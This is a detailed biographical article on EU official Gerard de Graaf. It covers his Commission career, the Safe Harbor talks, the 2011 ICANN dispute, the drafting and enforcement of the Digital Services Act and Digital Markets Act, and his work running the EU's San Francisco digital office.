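# Gerard de Graaf: his European Commission career and his work as EU digital envoy in San Francisco

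## Background and Commission posts, 1991 to 2010

Gerard de Graaf is a Dutch official of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. He has been the EU's Senior Envoy for Digital to the United States and head of its San Francisco office since 1 September 2022. Before that he was a director in the Commission's department for digital policy. *Gerard de Graaf*, his official biography from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two 2022 laws on online platforms, among his responsibilities there.

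Many of the companies most affected by the AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, have their headquarters in California. De Graaf's career matters to AI governance because the EU sent him there to deal with them. He had already been posted to Washington for four years at the end of the 1990s, during a dispute over whether American companies had to follow European rules on personal data.

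### What Commission officials do

The Commission proposes EU laws and enforces some of them. Commissioners, one from each member state, take its political decisions. Career officials work under them in departments called directorates-general, or DGs. A director-general runs each DG, directors run its directorates, and heads of unit run the directorates' units, which typically have a couple of dozen people or fewer.

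Units do most of the drafting. A head of unit assigns the work, corrects the drafts and defends them in meetings. A director is responsible for several units and spends more time arguing with other departments, national governments, members of parliament and lobbyists. Only the commissioners can decide that the Commission will propose a law.

A proposal usually starts in a unit of the DG responsible for the subject. The unit consults companies and the public and writes an assessment of the options' impact and likely costs. Other departments and the Commission's lawyers comment, and then the commissioners adopt the text. It goes to the elected European Parliament and to the Council, made up of national ministers, and each can rewrite it. They negotiate their differences in meetings that Commission officials also attend, and the law passes only when both have approved the same wording. Parliament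 gained this equal say in 1993, at first over a limited range of laws. A regulation applies directly across the EU, while a directive sets a result that each member state must write its own law to reach.

An official who was "responsible" for an EU law prepared and defended a text that politicians then changed and adopted. The official had influence over the law, but an outsider can rarely trace a specific clause to a specific official.

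### From market research to Brussels

De Graaf studied geography and regional planning at the Free University in Amsterdam and then European studies at the Catholic University in Leuven, Belgium. He started out in business and, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, ran his own industrial market research company. The profile dates from his time as a director and gives the fullest chronology of his career.

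He then went to the Benelux Economic Union of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, where he worked on removing border controls within Europe, according to the World Economic Forum's *Gerard de Graaf*. The EEAS biography also lists the Schengen secretariat, which served the 1985 agreement to abolish checks at shared borders. The Benelux secretariat also did this work for Schengen, so the two entries may well describe one job.

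De Graaf joined the Commission in 1991 and worked on financial services and public procurement, the rules under which governments buy goods and services. The EU was then finishing its single market programme, which included work in both areas to let firms from one member state bid for contracts or sell insurance in another. Dodis, the online database of Swiss diplomatic documents, lists a Gerard de Graaf who worked in the Commission department for financial institutions and company law in 1994 and appears in a Swiss memo from that March about trade talks in Brussels. The name, year and subject fit, but the entry does not confirm that he is the same man.

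De Graaf was trade counsellor in Washington from 1997 to 2001. He then headed the policy unit in DG Internal Market from 2001 to 2005 and a policy coordination unit in the Secretariat-General from 2005 to 2010. After that he was head of unit for innovation policy in the research department.

The biographies differ on some details. EEAS gives his degrees as Economic Geography and European Economics and Law, while the others all list Social Geography and European Studies; this may only be a difference in translation. Only the European Internet Forum's profile mentions the market research company, and it leaves out Benelux and Schengen. At some point in the 1990s he was private assistant to a Director-General, a job that puts a junior official close to the top of a department. The World Economic Forum's page mentions this job, as does *Gerard de Graaf* on ICANNWiki, a wiki about the body that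 coordinates internet domain names. Neither names the Director-General or gives the years.

The dates on two of the pages also need care. The World Economic Forum page lists his 2005 job as his "current position" under a heading that gives his 2022 title. The ICANNWiki page describes him as a head of unit and a director at the same time, apparently because it merges two old biographies. None of the four pages gives a date for anything before 1991.

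### Washington and the data dispute, 1997 to 2001

The Commission's delegation in Washington served as its embassy. A trade counsellor there follows American law and politics in a set of fields, reports to Brussels, and explains European policy to American officials and companies. The World Economic Forum and the European Internet Forum both list de Graaf's fields as including financial services, procurement and technology. The European Internet Forum adds e-commerce and data protection, the only one of these fields that came close to causing a trade war.

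The EU had adopted its Data Protection Directive in October 1995, and member states had to apply it from October 1998. Most of it governed what organisations inside the EU could do with information about people. To stop companies from escaping the rules by moving their files abroad, it also barred them from sending such information to any country without an "adequate" level of protection. The United States had no general privacy law, only statutes for particular sectors, and left the rest largely to companies' own promises. If the EU found this inadequate, a European subsidiary might lose the right to send its personnel records to its US headquarters. Trade between the EU and the United States came to roughly $350 billion in 1999, and a good deal of it depended on moving personal data.

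The US government at first refused to accept the rules. Chapman (1998) reported in the Brussels weekly European Voice that in February 1998 President Clinton's internet adviser, Ira Magaziner, said the US would "fight very strongly" against them and go to the World Trade Organisation if necessary. Sir Leon Brittan, the EU's trade commissioner, called the threat premature. By late September, a month before the deadline, European Voice (1998) was writing of the world's first "cyber trade war", and top officials were about to meet in Brussels and again in Washington two weeks later.

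The deadline passed and the data kept flowing while the talks went on. David Aaron, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, led the talks for the American side, and John Mogg, director-general of DG Internal Market, led them for the European side. The two met on 1 December 1998. Kellerhals (1998) reported in *U.S. and EU Officials Press Ahead with Talks on Data Privacy* that the Americans were pressing to come closer to a deal by late January. The deal took another year and a half. In June 1999 a Commission spokeswoman told European Voice (1999) that one sticking point was how much time American companies should get to put the privacy principles into practice.

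The EU's national privacy regulators, who met as the Article 29 Working Party, also had concerns. They had already issued three opinions that year when they sent a further list, *Working document on the current state of play of the ongoing discussions* (1999), to the committee of member states that had to vote on any deal. The negotiators could not tell the press that the package was in its "finalization stages" until February 2000, after about eight hours of meetings in Brussels, according to the transcript *Data Protection Discussions* (2000).

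The result was Safe Harbor, which the Commission approved in July 2000. It worked like this:

1. The Commerce Department published a set of privacy principles, with official answers to frequently asked questions.
2. An American company could choose to sign up. It certified to the Department that it followed the principles, announced this publicly and went onto a public list.
3. European organisations could then send it personal data without extra safeguards, and national authorities in the EU had to waive prior authorisation or grant it automatically.
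4. If the company broke its word, an American authority dealt with it.

The last step mattered most because it made a company's promise to follow the principles enforceable, even though joining was voluntary. The decision, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, required participants to be subject to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, or to a similar body. A company that publicly promised to follow the principles and then ignored them was deceiving its customers, which American law already prohibited.

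In a letter to the Commerce Department, Mogg explained how the Commission interpreted the deal (European Commission, 2000). He wrote that reliance on American enforcement was a "fundamental aspect" of the finding that protection was adequate. If an American enforcement body failed to do its job, the Commission could suspend or reverse the decision as it applied to that body. He added that the Commission still preferred its own approach to the American one: "We continue to prefer legally binding data protection rules". Companies that did not want to join could use contracts with their European partners instead. Financial services had to wait because the United States was still writing the privacy rules under its new banking law.

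De Graaf very probably worked on Safe Harbor, since data protection was in his portfolio and he was in Washington for the whole negotiation. But the evidence does not justify calling him one of its negotiators, because Mogg led the talks from Brussels and signed the letter there, and the letter mentions neither de Graaf nor the delegation. A counsellor in such talks would usually report on what Congress and the agencies were likely to accept and explain the directive to worried companies.

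That supporting work may still have mattered more than it seems. The political scientist Farrell (2003), in *Constructing the International Foundations of E-Commerce*, argued that standard models of bargaining, in which each side gives ground according to its strength, cannot explain the outcome. Farrell found that Safe Harbor was a new mixture of the European and American approaches, in which governments set the framework and private bodies carried it out, and that the two sides arrived at it through argument and persuasion. If so, it mattered that people on each side could explain their own system to the other. Farrell was describing the negotiation as a whole, though, and did not credit any individual counsellor with the result.

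Safe Harbor lasted fifteen years, until the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the Commission's decision behind it invalid on 6 October 2015 (*The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision is invalid*, 2015). The case began after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, when Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian, complained about Facebook's transfers of his data. Safe Harbor's principles bound companies but not American authorities, and national security and law enforcement requirements overrode them. The Court also held that national regulators must be able to examine a complaint even where the Commission has found a country's data protection adequate.

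Safe Harbor's weakness was visible in 2000. In his letter, Mogg accepted that US law could authorise exceptions to the principles, "in the expectation" that these would mostly serve a public interest and stay within what the directive allowed. He asked to reopen the matter if that proved wrong. The negotiators had concentrated on what companies might do with people's data, but the court struck down the arrangement because of what a government did with it. Safe Harbor averted a trade war but failed to guarantee European privacy rights, and the EU took a long time to find that out. The same court struck down its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, and a third arrangement has been in place since 2023.

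### Coordinating the Lisbon strategy, 2001 to 2010

In 2001 de Graaf returned to Brussels to head the policy unit of DG Internal Market, the department that had negotiated Safe Harbor. The biographies give his title and dates but do not describe what the unit produced.

In 2005, de Graaf became a head of unit in the Secretariat-General, the department that serves the Commission's president and coordinates the other departments. He worked mainly on the EU's plans for economic reform, first the Lisbon strategy and then its successor, Europe 2020.

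National leaders had launched the Lisbon strategy in 2000 to make the EU "the most dynamic and competitive knowledge-based economy in the world" by 2010. Its two main targets were 70% employment among working-age people and research and development spending of 3% of GDP. National governments controlled most of the relevant policies, so the Commission could not simply legislate. The EU agreed common guidelines, each government wrote a national reform programme, and the Commission commented and drafted recommendations for individual countries. Governments could ignore these recommendations, and some did. By 2005 the strategy had so many goals that the EU relaunched it around growth and jobs, with four priority areas. De Graaf took up his post that year.

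The EU missed both targets. The European Commission's *Lisbon Strategy evaluation document* (2010) reports that employment rose from 62% in 2000 to 66% in 2008, halfway to the goal, before the financial crisis pushed it down again. Research spending rose from 1.82% of GDP to 1.9%, less than a tenth of the way to its target. The Commission argued that it would be "too simplistic" to call the strategy a failure on these grounds, and pointed to 18 million new jobs before the crisis and a broad consensus on reform. It was evaluating its own work, and it conceded that it could not always show that the reforms had caused the growth. The research shortfall is harder to explain away, because a strong economy does not raise research spending as a share of GDP in the way it raises employment.

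According to the same document, there were too many EU-level targets, the guidelines were a "catch-all" without priorities, and communication was an "Achilles' heel". A coordinating unit bears more responsibility for these problems than for the employment rate, but national leaders had chosen many of the goals before de Graaf arrived, and a head of unit in Brussels could not make national governments spend more on research.

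The Commission proposed the Europe 2020 strategy in March 2010, with five headline targets. The strategy kept the target of spending 3% of GDP on research and aimed for 75% of people aged 20 to 64 to be in work. The EU again missed both targets. In 2020, a pandemic year, it spent about 2.3% of GDP on research, and employment was about 72%. But it met its target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

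The strategy included several large initiatives, among them a Digital Agenda and an Innovation Union. According to ICANNWiki, de Graaf's unit managed them. The World Economic Forum says only that he was "involved in preparation", which is more plausible because other departments ran the initiatives day to day. He then moved to one of those departments, the research DG, as head of innovation policy. The Commission published the Innovation Union plan on 6 October 2010, together with a staff paper on the economic case for it, *A Rationale for Action* (2010). No biography gives the month of his move, so he may have worked on the plan from the Secretariat-General, the research DG, or both. In 2011 he became a director in the department for digital policy.

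## Making digital law in Brussels, 2011 to 2022

De Graaf spent eleven years as a director in the Commission's digital department, which changed its name from DG Information Society and Media to DG CNECT in 2012. He ran three directorates, but his biographies give few dates for these posts, so most have to be inferred from other evidence.

He began with audiovisual policy, cybersecurity and international affairs. ICANNWiki gives his 2011 title as director for audiovisual, media and internet, and lists him on the management board of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

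His telecoms post probably came next. According to the European Commission's *Who we are and what we do*, a guide to the department from about 2012, the telecoms directorate checked that member states applied EU telecoms law and took legal action against those that did not. It also worked on roaming, radio spectrum and broadband. The guide does not name the directors, and no biography gives the dates he held the post.

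By 2017 he was director for the Digital Single Market, according to the European Economic Congress, a conference in Poland. The title came from a May 2015 strategy to remove national barriers to online trade. The European Internet Forum lists among his tasks e-commerce, copyright reform and the digital part of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme. A biography that appears to be later, from the Brussels forum Knowledge4Innovation, adds blockchain and digital skills.

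The same directorate then became Digital Transformation. The International Institute of Communications lists the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and about ten other subjects among the directorate's responsibilities. One was the digital share of the EU's pandemic recovery fund, so the list must date from 2020 or later.

### The ICANN dispute of 2011

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a non-profit organisation in California. Among other things, it decides which domain name endings, such as .com, can exist. In 2011 it did part of this work under the IANA contract with the US Department of Commerce. Companies, engineers and civil society groups develop ICANN's policies, and its board takes the final decisions. Governments sit on a Governmental Advisory Committee. The board can reject the committee's advice, but it must first look for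 a solution both sides can accept and then explain its refusal.

ICANN's board was about to allow hundreds of new domain endings and would charge $185,000 per application. Governments had filed about 80 objections, according to *Kroes slams ICANN new gTLD approval* (Murphy, 2011), and only a handful remained when the board and the committee met in Singapore on 19 June. It was de Graaf's first ICANN meeting as the Commission's representative.

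One remaining objection concerned trademarks. Before a new ending opened to the public, trademark owners would get a "sunrise" period to claim matching names. The board wanted them to prove that they used the mark, because speculators had abused earlier sunrise periods. According to the Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who study internet policy, speculators would register a common word as a trademark for about $50 wherever this was easy, claim the matching domain names and resell them. American law generally requires proof of use for a trademark, while many European countries register marks without it, so European governments called the board's rule discriminatory. Peter Dengate Thrush, ICANN's chairman, replied that everyone would have to produce the same evidence.

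Both descriptions were accurate, because the rule was the same for everyone but added a burden for Europeans with valid, unused marks. Egypt's delegate made the point better than de Graaf did, saying that a rule letting everyone in the room speak freely, but only in English, would not be fair. But the board had the stronger argument. Trademark law doesn't give anyone first refusal on a domain name, so ICANN was granting an extra privilege and could attach conditions to it.

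De Graaf lost patience during this argument. ICANN's official transcript, *New gTLDs and Applicant Guidebook Meeting with Board/GAC* (2011), records the speaker for the "European Commission", whom press reports identify as de Graaf, calling the exchange "a discussion between the deaf and the stupid, in a way". He then asked why ICANN did not make the European trademark regime the model for the rest of the world.

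Other versions of the remark appeared the same day. TheDomains' *ICANN/GAC Session Marred by Name Calling, Disagreement* (2011) quoted him as telling the chairman he wasn't sure if "he was talking to the deaf or stupid", and Neylon (2011), in *EU Rep Refers to ICANN as “deaf or stupid”*, used nearly the same words. That wording insults the board, while the transcript's describes two sides failing to communicate and leaves open which is which. Dutch and French both have an expression, "a conversation of the deaf", for people talking past each other, and de Graaf may have started from that. ICANN warns that its transcript is not an authoritative record, but McCarthy (2011), in the very critical article *EC policy papers on ICANN*, gave the same wording as the transcript.

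The remark was rude in either version. Neylon, who ran an Irish company selling domain names, called de Graaf "downright rude and confrontational". The Internet Governance Project later wrote in *Payback time* (2011) that he had pounded the table with his fist. A transcript cannot confirm this, and neither TheDomains nor Neylon mentions it.

He did better on competition. ICANN had kept registries, which run domain endings, separate from registrars, which sell names to the public, but its board now planned to let one company do both. The Commission asked ICANN to keep the separation for the time being and decide the matter independently of the launch. The US Department of Justice had also written to ICANN with concerns. The board's plan relied partly on referring problems to competition authorities, but de Graaf explained that EU authorities enforce competition law after the fact and cannot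 give companies blanket assurances beforehand.

Bertrand de La Chapelle, a board member, then conceded that the board "maybe went too far" in planning to hand such problems back to the authorities. De Graaf had won the point, but he replied that he found it interesting that board members thought they knew more about competition than the competition authorities. This annoyed Erika Mann, a board member who had sat in the European Parliament for fifteen years and understood the EU's position very well. She said she felt "a little bit attacked".

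The next day the board approved the programme by 13 votes to 1, with two abstentions (Murphy, *New gTLD program approved*, 2011). According to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2011), the board protected Red Cross and Olympic names at the top level in the first round and stopped trying to prescribe the form of governments' advice. It kept the proof-of-use rule. It also went ahead with joint ownership for new endings, but put off any change to the ownership rules for existing ones, pending talks with competition authorities. In the Governmental Advisory Committee's *GAC Communiqué* (2011), governments complained that the board had not followed several parts of their advice, but acknowledged that it had followed others.

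De Graaf's commissioner, Neelie Kroes, shared his substantive position. Her spokesman told Ermert (2011, *EU's Kroes Not Amused By ICANN Decision On New TLDs*) that she was "disappointed", and she called for "specific actions" to remedy the model's deficiencies.

Some of those actions became public at the end of August, when McCarthy's news site .nxt published six leaked Commission papers. The European Commission's *New gTLD process* (2011), one of the six, contained these proposals for the next IANA contract:

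- If governments issued an early warning about a proposed ending, the applicant would have to show support from the relevant internet community.
- Governments could draw up a list of names for every new registry to reserve or block.
- Governments could raise "a serious public order concern" about a name already in use, with a view to the registry taking it down.

Another paper, which Murphy (2011) quoted in *What Europe's demands mean for new gTLDs*, proposed letting ICANN reject governments' consensus advice only if the advice conflicted with ICANN's legal obligations or threatened the domain name system's stability or security.

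Milton Mueller, an academic at the Internet Governance Project, saw the papers as revenge for Singapore. In CircleID's *Who Wrote Those ICANN Papers, Anyway*, he argued that they would give governments a veto over every new domain. He drew on one passage in which the Commission wanted new domain endings to have "consensus support" and another in which it wanted the governments' committee to define consensus. But the second passage also discusses the committee's own effectiveness, so the Commission may have meant only that governments should decide how they reach agreement among themselves. The takedown proposal is harder to defend because the paper mentions no court, appeal or definition of public order. Murphy pointed out that Egypt's former government could have used such a power against Twitter.

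McCarthy blamed "De Graaf's team" for the papers and reported that EU member states were furious about its methods. But no paper names an author, and Goslings attributed them to the whole department in *European Commission calls for greater government control over Internet* (2011). McCarthy also found sensible ideas in the papers, such as stricter conflict-of-interest rules, and thought ICANN had caused many of its own problems by treating governments arrogantly.

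The Commission got little of this at the time. The US government dropped the "consensus support" wording from the IANA contract it awarded in 2012, and ICANN kept its proof-of-use rule for sunrise registrations. Governments' advice gained weight in 2016, when ICANN changed its bylaws to require a 60% board vote to reject the committee's consensus advice. That change followed years of negotiation among many parties, and nothing connects it to what de Graaf did in Singapore.

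### What the DSA and the DMA require

De Graaf could only advise in Singapore, but a decade later his directorate was preparing two laws that would be binding on companies, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Commission proposed both on 15 December 2020.

The DSA governs how online services deal with illegal content and other risks. It covers services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based, and its duties increase with a service's role and size. Internet access providers have only basic obligations. Hosting services must let people report illegal content and must give reasons when they remove something. Online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces must also let users appeal. They may not profile children to target them with advertising or use designs that trick people into choices. Small companies are exempt from most of the platform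 rules.

The DSA places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Every year they must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, for example to elections or to children, and act to reduce them. They must pay for independent audits, publish an archive of the advertisements they carry and give qualified researchers access to data. The DSA leaves it to other laws to define what content is illegal. It keeps the older EU rule that a host is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, provided it acts once it finds out.

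National regulators supervise most services, but only the Commission enforces the special duties that apply to the largest ones. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The DMA deals with market power. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses need in order to reach customers. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three tests:

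1. It has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the same core service in at least three member states.
2. That service, for example a search engine, app store or operating system, has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
3. It has passed the user test in each of the last three years.

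The company can contest the presumption. Once the Commission designates it as a gatekeeper, the company has six months to comply with a list of dos and don'ts. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' in its search results, or combine personal data from different services without consent. It must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere and allow rival app stores on its phones. Ordinary competition cases require the authority to define a market and prove harm, which can take a decade. Under the DMA, the Commission doesn't have to do either. The Commission enforces the law itself and can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or up to 20% for repeat offences.

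The two proposals went through Parliament and the Council side by side:

| Step | DSA | DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Council's negotiating position | 25 November 2021 | 25 November 2021 |
| Parliament's negotiating position | 20 January 2022 | 15 December 2021 |
| Political agreement | 23 April 2022 | 24 March 2022 |
| Parliament's final vote | 5 July 2022 | 5 July 2022 |
| Council's final approval | 4 October 2022 | 18 July 2022 |

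De Graaf had already been in San Francisco for a month when the Council approved the DSA.

### Was he the "chief architect"?

The label comes from a letter by US Senator Ted Cruz. Other descriptions are more modest. Euronews called him "one of the masterminds" of the DSA, and the EEAS biography says only that he was responsible for both laws.

The political decision to legislate came from above de Graaf. Ursula von der Leyen promised a Digital Services Act in July 2019, before taking office as Commission president. Commissioners Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton presented the two proposals. De Graaf's directorate shared the work on the DMA with the competition department, which answered to Vestager.

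Much of the design was nevertheless already in the Commission's proposals of December 2020. The DSA proposal contained the tiers, the 45 million threshold, the risk assessments, the audits and the 6% fine. The DMA proposal contained the gatekeeper presumption, the list of duties and the 10% fine. De Graaf's directorate very likely had a large part in this, though the public evidence doesn't connect him personally with any clause.

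Parliament and the Council then made significant changes to the proposals. National regulators were originally to act first against the largest platforms, but the Council wanted the Commission to police them directly. Parliament pushed for the DSA's limits on targeted advertising and for the DMA's requirement that large messaging services open up to smaller ones. The DMA's financial thresholds rose above the proposed €6.5 billion and €65 billion. De Graaf can fairly be called "one of the architects" of these laws, but "chief" architect gives him credit, or blame, that belongs to the commissioners and legislators.

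He was also discussing platforms with the Americans while the laws were going through. The EU and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in 2021, and according to EEAS, he co-chaired two of its working groups, one on green technology and one on data governance and technology platforms. The platforms group could compare approaches to illegal content or researchers' access to data, but it could not amend an EU bill. In December 2021, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, complained publicly that the two proposals would hit American companies disproportionately.

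### His case for the two laws

De Graaf answered that complaint in a conversation at Stanford University soon after he moved to California. "We make no apology," he said, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

He compared platforms to banks. Nobody asks whether banks should be regulated, he argued, and platforms have become just as essential to the economy, so they "must accept responsibility". The comparison is a good argument for having rules, but it helps less in choosing them. Bank supervisors can measure capital against losses, but nobody has a comparable measure for a platform's effect on an election. Platforms also carry speech, and a company facing a 6% fine may remove lawful posts to be safe. The DSA's appeal rights are meant to limit this, but they help only people who appeal. The companies complained that both laws were vague.

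De Graaf argued for the DMA on the grounds that competition drives innovation. A company that earns plenty from "the old mousetrap", he said, has little reason to build a better one. But the gatekeepers spend tens of billions of dollars a year on research, which suggests that they do see a reason to innovate. His argument better fits app stores, where developers have few alternatives and Apple and Google set the terms. CEPA also raised the objection that the DMA might entrench the gatekeepers, as some critics say the EU's privacy law did, because large companies cope with complicated rules more easily. De Graaf insisted that the DMA would be different. He had a reason to think so, since its duties apply only to gatekeepers, while the privacy law applies to nearly everyone.

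The DMA's early results are mixed. Apple had to allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU from March 2024. A few months later it held back its new AI features there, blaming the DMA, and released them on European iPhones only in spring 2025. It is too early to say whether the law has produced more innovation overall.

His third argument was that the rules treat companies equally, applying to "not just US companies, but European companies, and companies from China and Japan". This holds up well for the DSA, since the Commission's first list of very large platforms included Zalando, a German fashion retailer, and AliExpress from China. It is weaker for the DMA, since five of the first six gatekeepers were American and the sixth was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. De Graaf acknowledged that most gatekeepers would be American, and added that many American companies wanted the law because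 they depended on those gatekeepers. Thresholds that mention no nationality can still be set with particular companies in mind, and Parliament's lead negotiator, Andreas Schwab, had openly suggested concentrating on the five biggest American ones. But most of the largest platforms were already American, so any law about the largest platforms would have had much the same result.

De Graaf also expected other countries to borrow from the two laws, and mentioned Japan and "a lot of bills on the Hill". Japan passed a law on smartphone app stores and operating systems in 2024. The main bills in Congress expired without passing at the end of 2022.

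### Two forecasts

De Graaf told Bloomberg News in October 2022 that "there will be litigation." The article, which The Star ran as *EU's digital diplomat to Silicon Valley braces for tech lawsuits*, named Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple as the likely plaintiffs. Zalando was the first to sue, in June 2023, over its designation under the DSA. Amazon followed in July. Meta, Apple and ByteDance challenged DMA designations that November, while Google accepted its designation as a gatekeeper.

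The Commission has won most of the early rulings. The EU's General Court rejected ByteDance's case in 2024 and Zalando's and Amazon's in 2025. But Meta and TikTok won a case in September 2025 over how the Commission had calculated their DSA supervision fees. In April 2025 the Commission imposed the first DMA fines, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta, and both companies challenged them in court.

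De Graaf also made a riskier forecast in June 2024, when he told Euronews that the DSA investigations then under way "could take months, but not years". The Commission had opened its first, into Elon Musk's X, in December 2023. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening the case and about eighteen months after he spoke. That decision covered only misleading verification badges, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, and the part of the case about illegal content was still open. De Graaf had told Euronews that the Commission might split a case in this way to avoid delay, but doing so saved less time than he had expected.

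Other cases varied in length. The Commission closed its case on TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in 105 days, after TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. AliExpress took fifteen months to reach a partial settlement. The investigations of Facebook and Instagram that began in spring 2024 had produced only preliminary findings by October 2025. "Months" was far too optimistic unless a company was willing to give way quickly.

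## Setting up and running the EU office in San Francisco

The EU opened its San Francisco office on 1 September 2022 and put de Graaf in charge. EU and American leaders had promised closer cooperation on technology at their summit in June 2021, where they also set up the Trade and Technology Council. The EU's foreign ministers followed up on 18 July 2022 with conclusions on "digital diplomacy", which called for making technology policy a core part of the EU's foreign relations.

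The Council gave the DMA its final approval on the same day, which probably explains the timing better than the summit does. Apple, Google and Meta, all based within about an hour's drive of San Francisco, would soon have to change products to comply.

The office's official tasks were to promote the EU's standards, technologies and rules and to strengthen cooperation with Americans, partly through the Trade and Technology Council, according to EEAS's *EU opens new Office in San Francisco to reinforce its Digital Diplomacy* (2022). Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, added cybersecurity and foreign disinformation to these tasks. Christian Borggreen of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Amazon, told Feingold (2022), in *Why the European Union is opening a Silicon Valley 'embassy'*, that the office would help companies understand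 the coming "wave of new EU regulation".

The office works under the authority of the EU Delegation in Washington, although journalists often call it an embassy. De Graaf's team had just grown from two people to four when he spoke to MLex for *EU's Silicon Valley envoy seeks to build new relationship with Big Tech* (2022), and it had five by March 2023. By comparison, the Washington delegation employed about 90 people in 2017, according to EEAS's *History of the EU Delegation in Washington, D.C* (2017). Like de Graaf, his deputy, Joanna Smolinska, came from DG CNECT and had worked on the DSA and the DMA.

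The Irish Consulate gave the team space on the 23rd floor of an office building in the financial district. De Graaf called this temporary, but in May 2026 the office was still receiving guests at the same address.

### Was it the first?

The European Commission's *Directory of the Commission of the European Communities* (1990) lists Bärbel Jacob as head of a San Francisco office at 44 Montgomery Street, around the corner from the present one. Like de Graaf's, it was an office of the Washington delegation. Politico's *The EU diplomat wooing and warning Silicon Valley* (2023) therefore incorrectly called de Graaf's office the EU's first in San Francisco, and Flaherty, in *EU opens Silicon Valley office to take on US tech*, incorrectly called it the first in Silicon Valley.

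The EU gave up its earlier presence in San Francisco in the 1990s, according to a CNBC story preserved on Newsio as *This Dutchman moved to San Francisco a year ago*. De Graaf told CNBC, with some sarcasm, that somebody with "infinite wisdom" had decided to leave just "when Silicon Valley was taking off". CNBC accurately described his task as "resurrecting" the office, and the Daily Journal's *Meet Gerard de Graaf, the EU's man in California* (2024) was also right to credit him with helping to "re-establish" the EU's presence.

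De Graaf runs the first EU office abroad devoted to technology and is the first digital envoy there. Denmark, an EU member, had already sent a "tech ambassador" to Silicon Valley in 2017.

### The daily work

De Graaf found that joint meetings with the big technology companies did not work in San Francisco, where they dislike talking in front of competitors, so the office meets each one separately. In Brussels, they all come when an official invites them to a meeting. He described this in *From Westphalia to San Francisco*, an EU Cyber Direct interview from his first year. He said the companies shared some worries about the DSA and the DMA, but each was also keen to see the rules apply in full to its rivals.

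De Graaf wanted to meet company leaders in person because companies need to know what the Commission expects long before a deadline. If Apple has to let people install apps from outside its own store, he told MLex, its engineers must redesign the software and keep it secure, which takes time. Lawyers and lobbyists in Brussels could pass messages on, but in California he could talk to the people who would decide. Roberto Viola, the head of DG CNECT, came over for such meetings within the first month.

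De Graaf also used the meetings to gather information. After the layoffs of early 2023, he asked companies whether they still had enough people to moderate content, and many assured him that they did. One social media platform, which he would not name, gave an answer "that was not entirely reassuring" because it had only one person in the region to watch for disinformation before Poland's October election. The DSA sets no minimum number of staff, so he could not demand more, but the Commission's enforcers would certainly want to know how few people the platform had.

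Early on, de Graaf told MLex to expect 10 to 15 gatekeepers under the DMA, including a few European companies and perhaps a Japanese one. In September 2023 the Commission named six, none of them European or Japanese. The error mattered because he had used the forecast to argue that the law did not single out the American giants. His estimate of 20 to 30 very large platforms under the DSA was much closer, as the first list had 19.

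Public briefings are the most visible part of the office's work. The main series is "Brussels to the Bay", and EEAS's *More from the EU Office in San Francisco* (2024) lists ten sessions between April 2023 and November 2024. Two were about AI governance, and one each was about the AI Act, the DMA and child safety online. Others covered elections, cybersecurity and clean energy.

The office also reports to Brussels on West Coast technology and policy. De Graaf called his team the EU's "eyes and ears". Diplomatic reports are normally confidential, so outsiders can't judge how good the office's reports are or tell whether anyone in Brussels acts on them.

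The office also supports visits by senior EU officials. Thierry Breton, one of the two commissioners behind the DSA and the DMA, formally opened it on 22 June 2023 and met the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on the same trip. Borrell spoke at its Europe Day reception in May 2024. Henna Virkkunen, who took over the technology portfolio at the end of that year, later came to meet the heads of Apple, Google, Salesforce and Anthropic, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen in the United States*. A local office is more useful for knowing what each company is likely to raise and for following up afterwards than for securing the meetings, since most chief executives would probably receive a commissioner without de Graaf's help.

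De Graaf also wanted to help European start-ups find American money. He told Wanat (2023), in *Meet the man tasked with opening Silicon Valley to European tech*, that rounds of $50 million to $100 million were still hard to raise in Europe. He proposed bringing over companies that the European Innovation Council, an EU investment body, had already backed, training their founders to pitch to Americans and introducing them to investors and customers. The office tried this with several companies in 2022, and he said all of them got funding.

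Every company raised money, but there were only a handful, an EU body had already picked them as promising, and some might have raised the money anyway. De Graaf admitted that the help could backfire if the best companies then moved to the United States, though he thought this was less of a danger than it used to be because engineers cost much less in Europe. When European founders and investors met at the office in May 2026, many still named access to finance as a main obstacle, along with Europe's fragmented market.

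### Three American audiences

De Graaf told EU Cyber Direct that there was no single American view of the DSA and the DMA. He divided the people he dealt with into three groups.

De Graaf said the large companies "perfectly" understood the laws and were preparing to comply because the European market mattered to them. He had told MLex much the same, that the negotiations were over and everyone was in "compliance mode". He was right about the engineering work but too hopeful about the politics. Within a year or so, several of these companies were suing the Commission, and in September 2025 Apple publicly called for the repeal of the DMA.

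The second group consisted of academics, civil society organisations and smaller businesses that depended on the gatekeepers. De Graaf found broad support among them, and said some hoped Europe would solve problems that American politics could not. He also met a few libertarians who wanted government to stay out. People who seek out an EU office are more likely than most to sympathise with it, so their support is weak evidence of American opinion in general. De Graaf also said that American law tends to deal with problems one at a time, so even people who agreed with the EU about the problems might not want a law as broad as the DSA.

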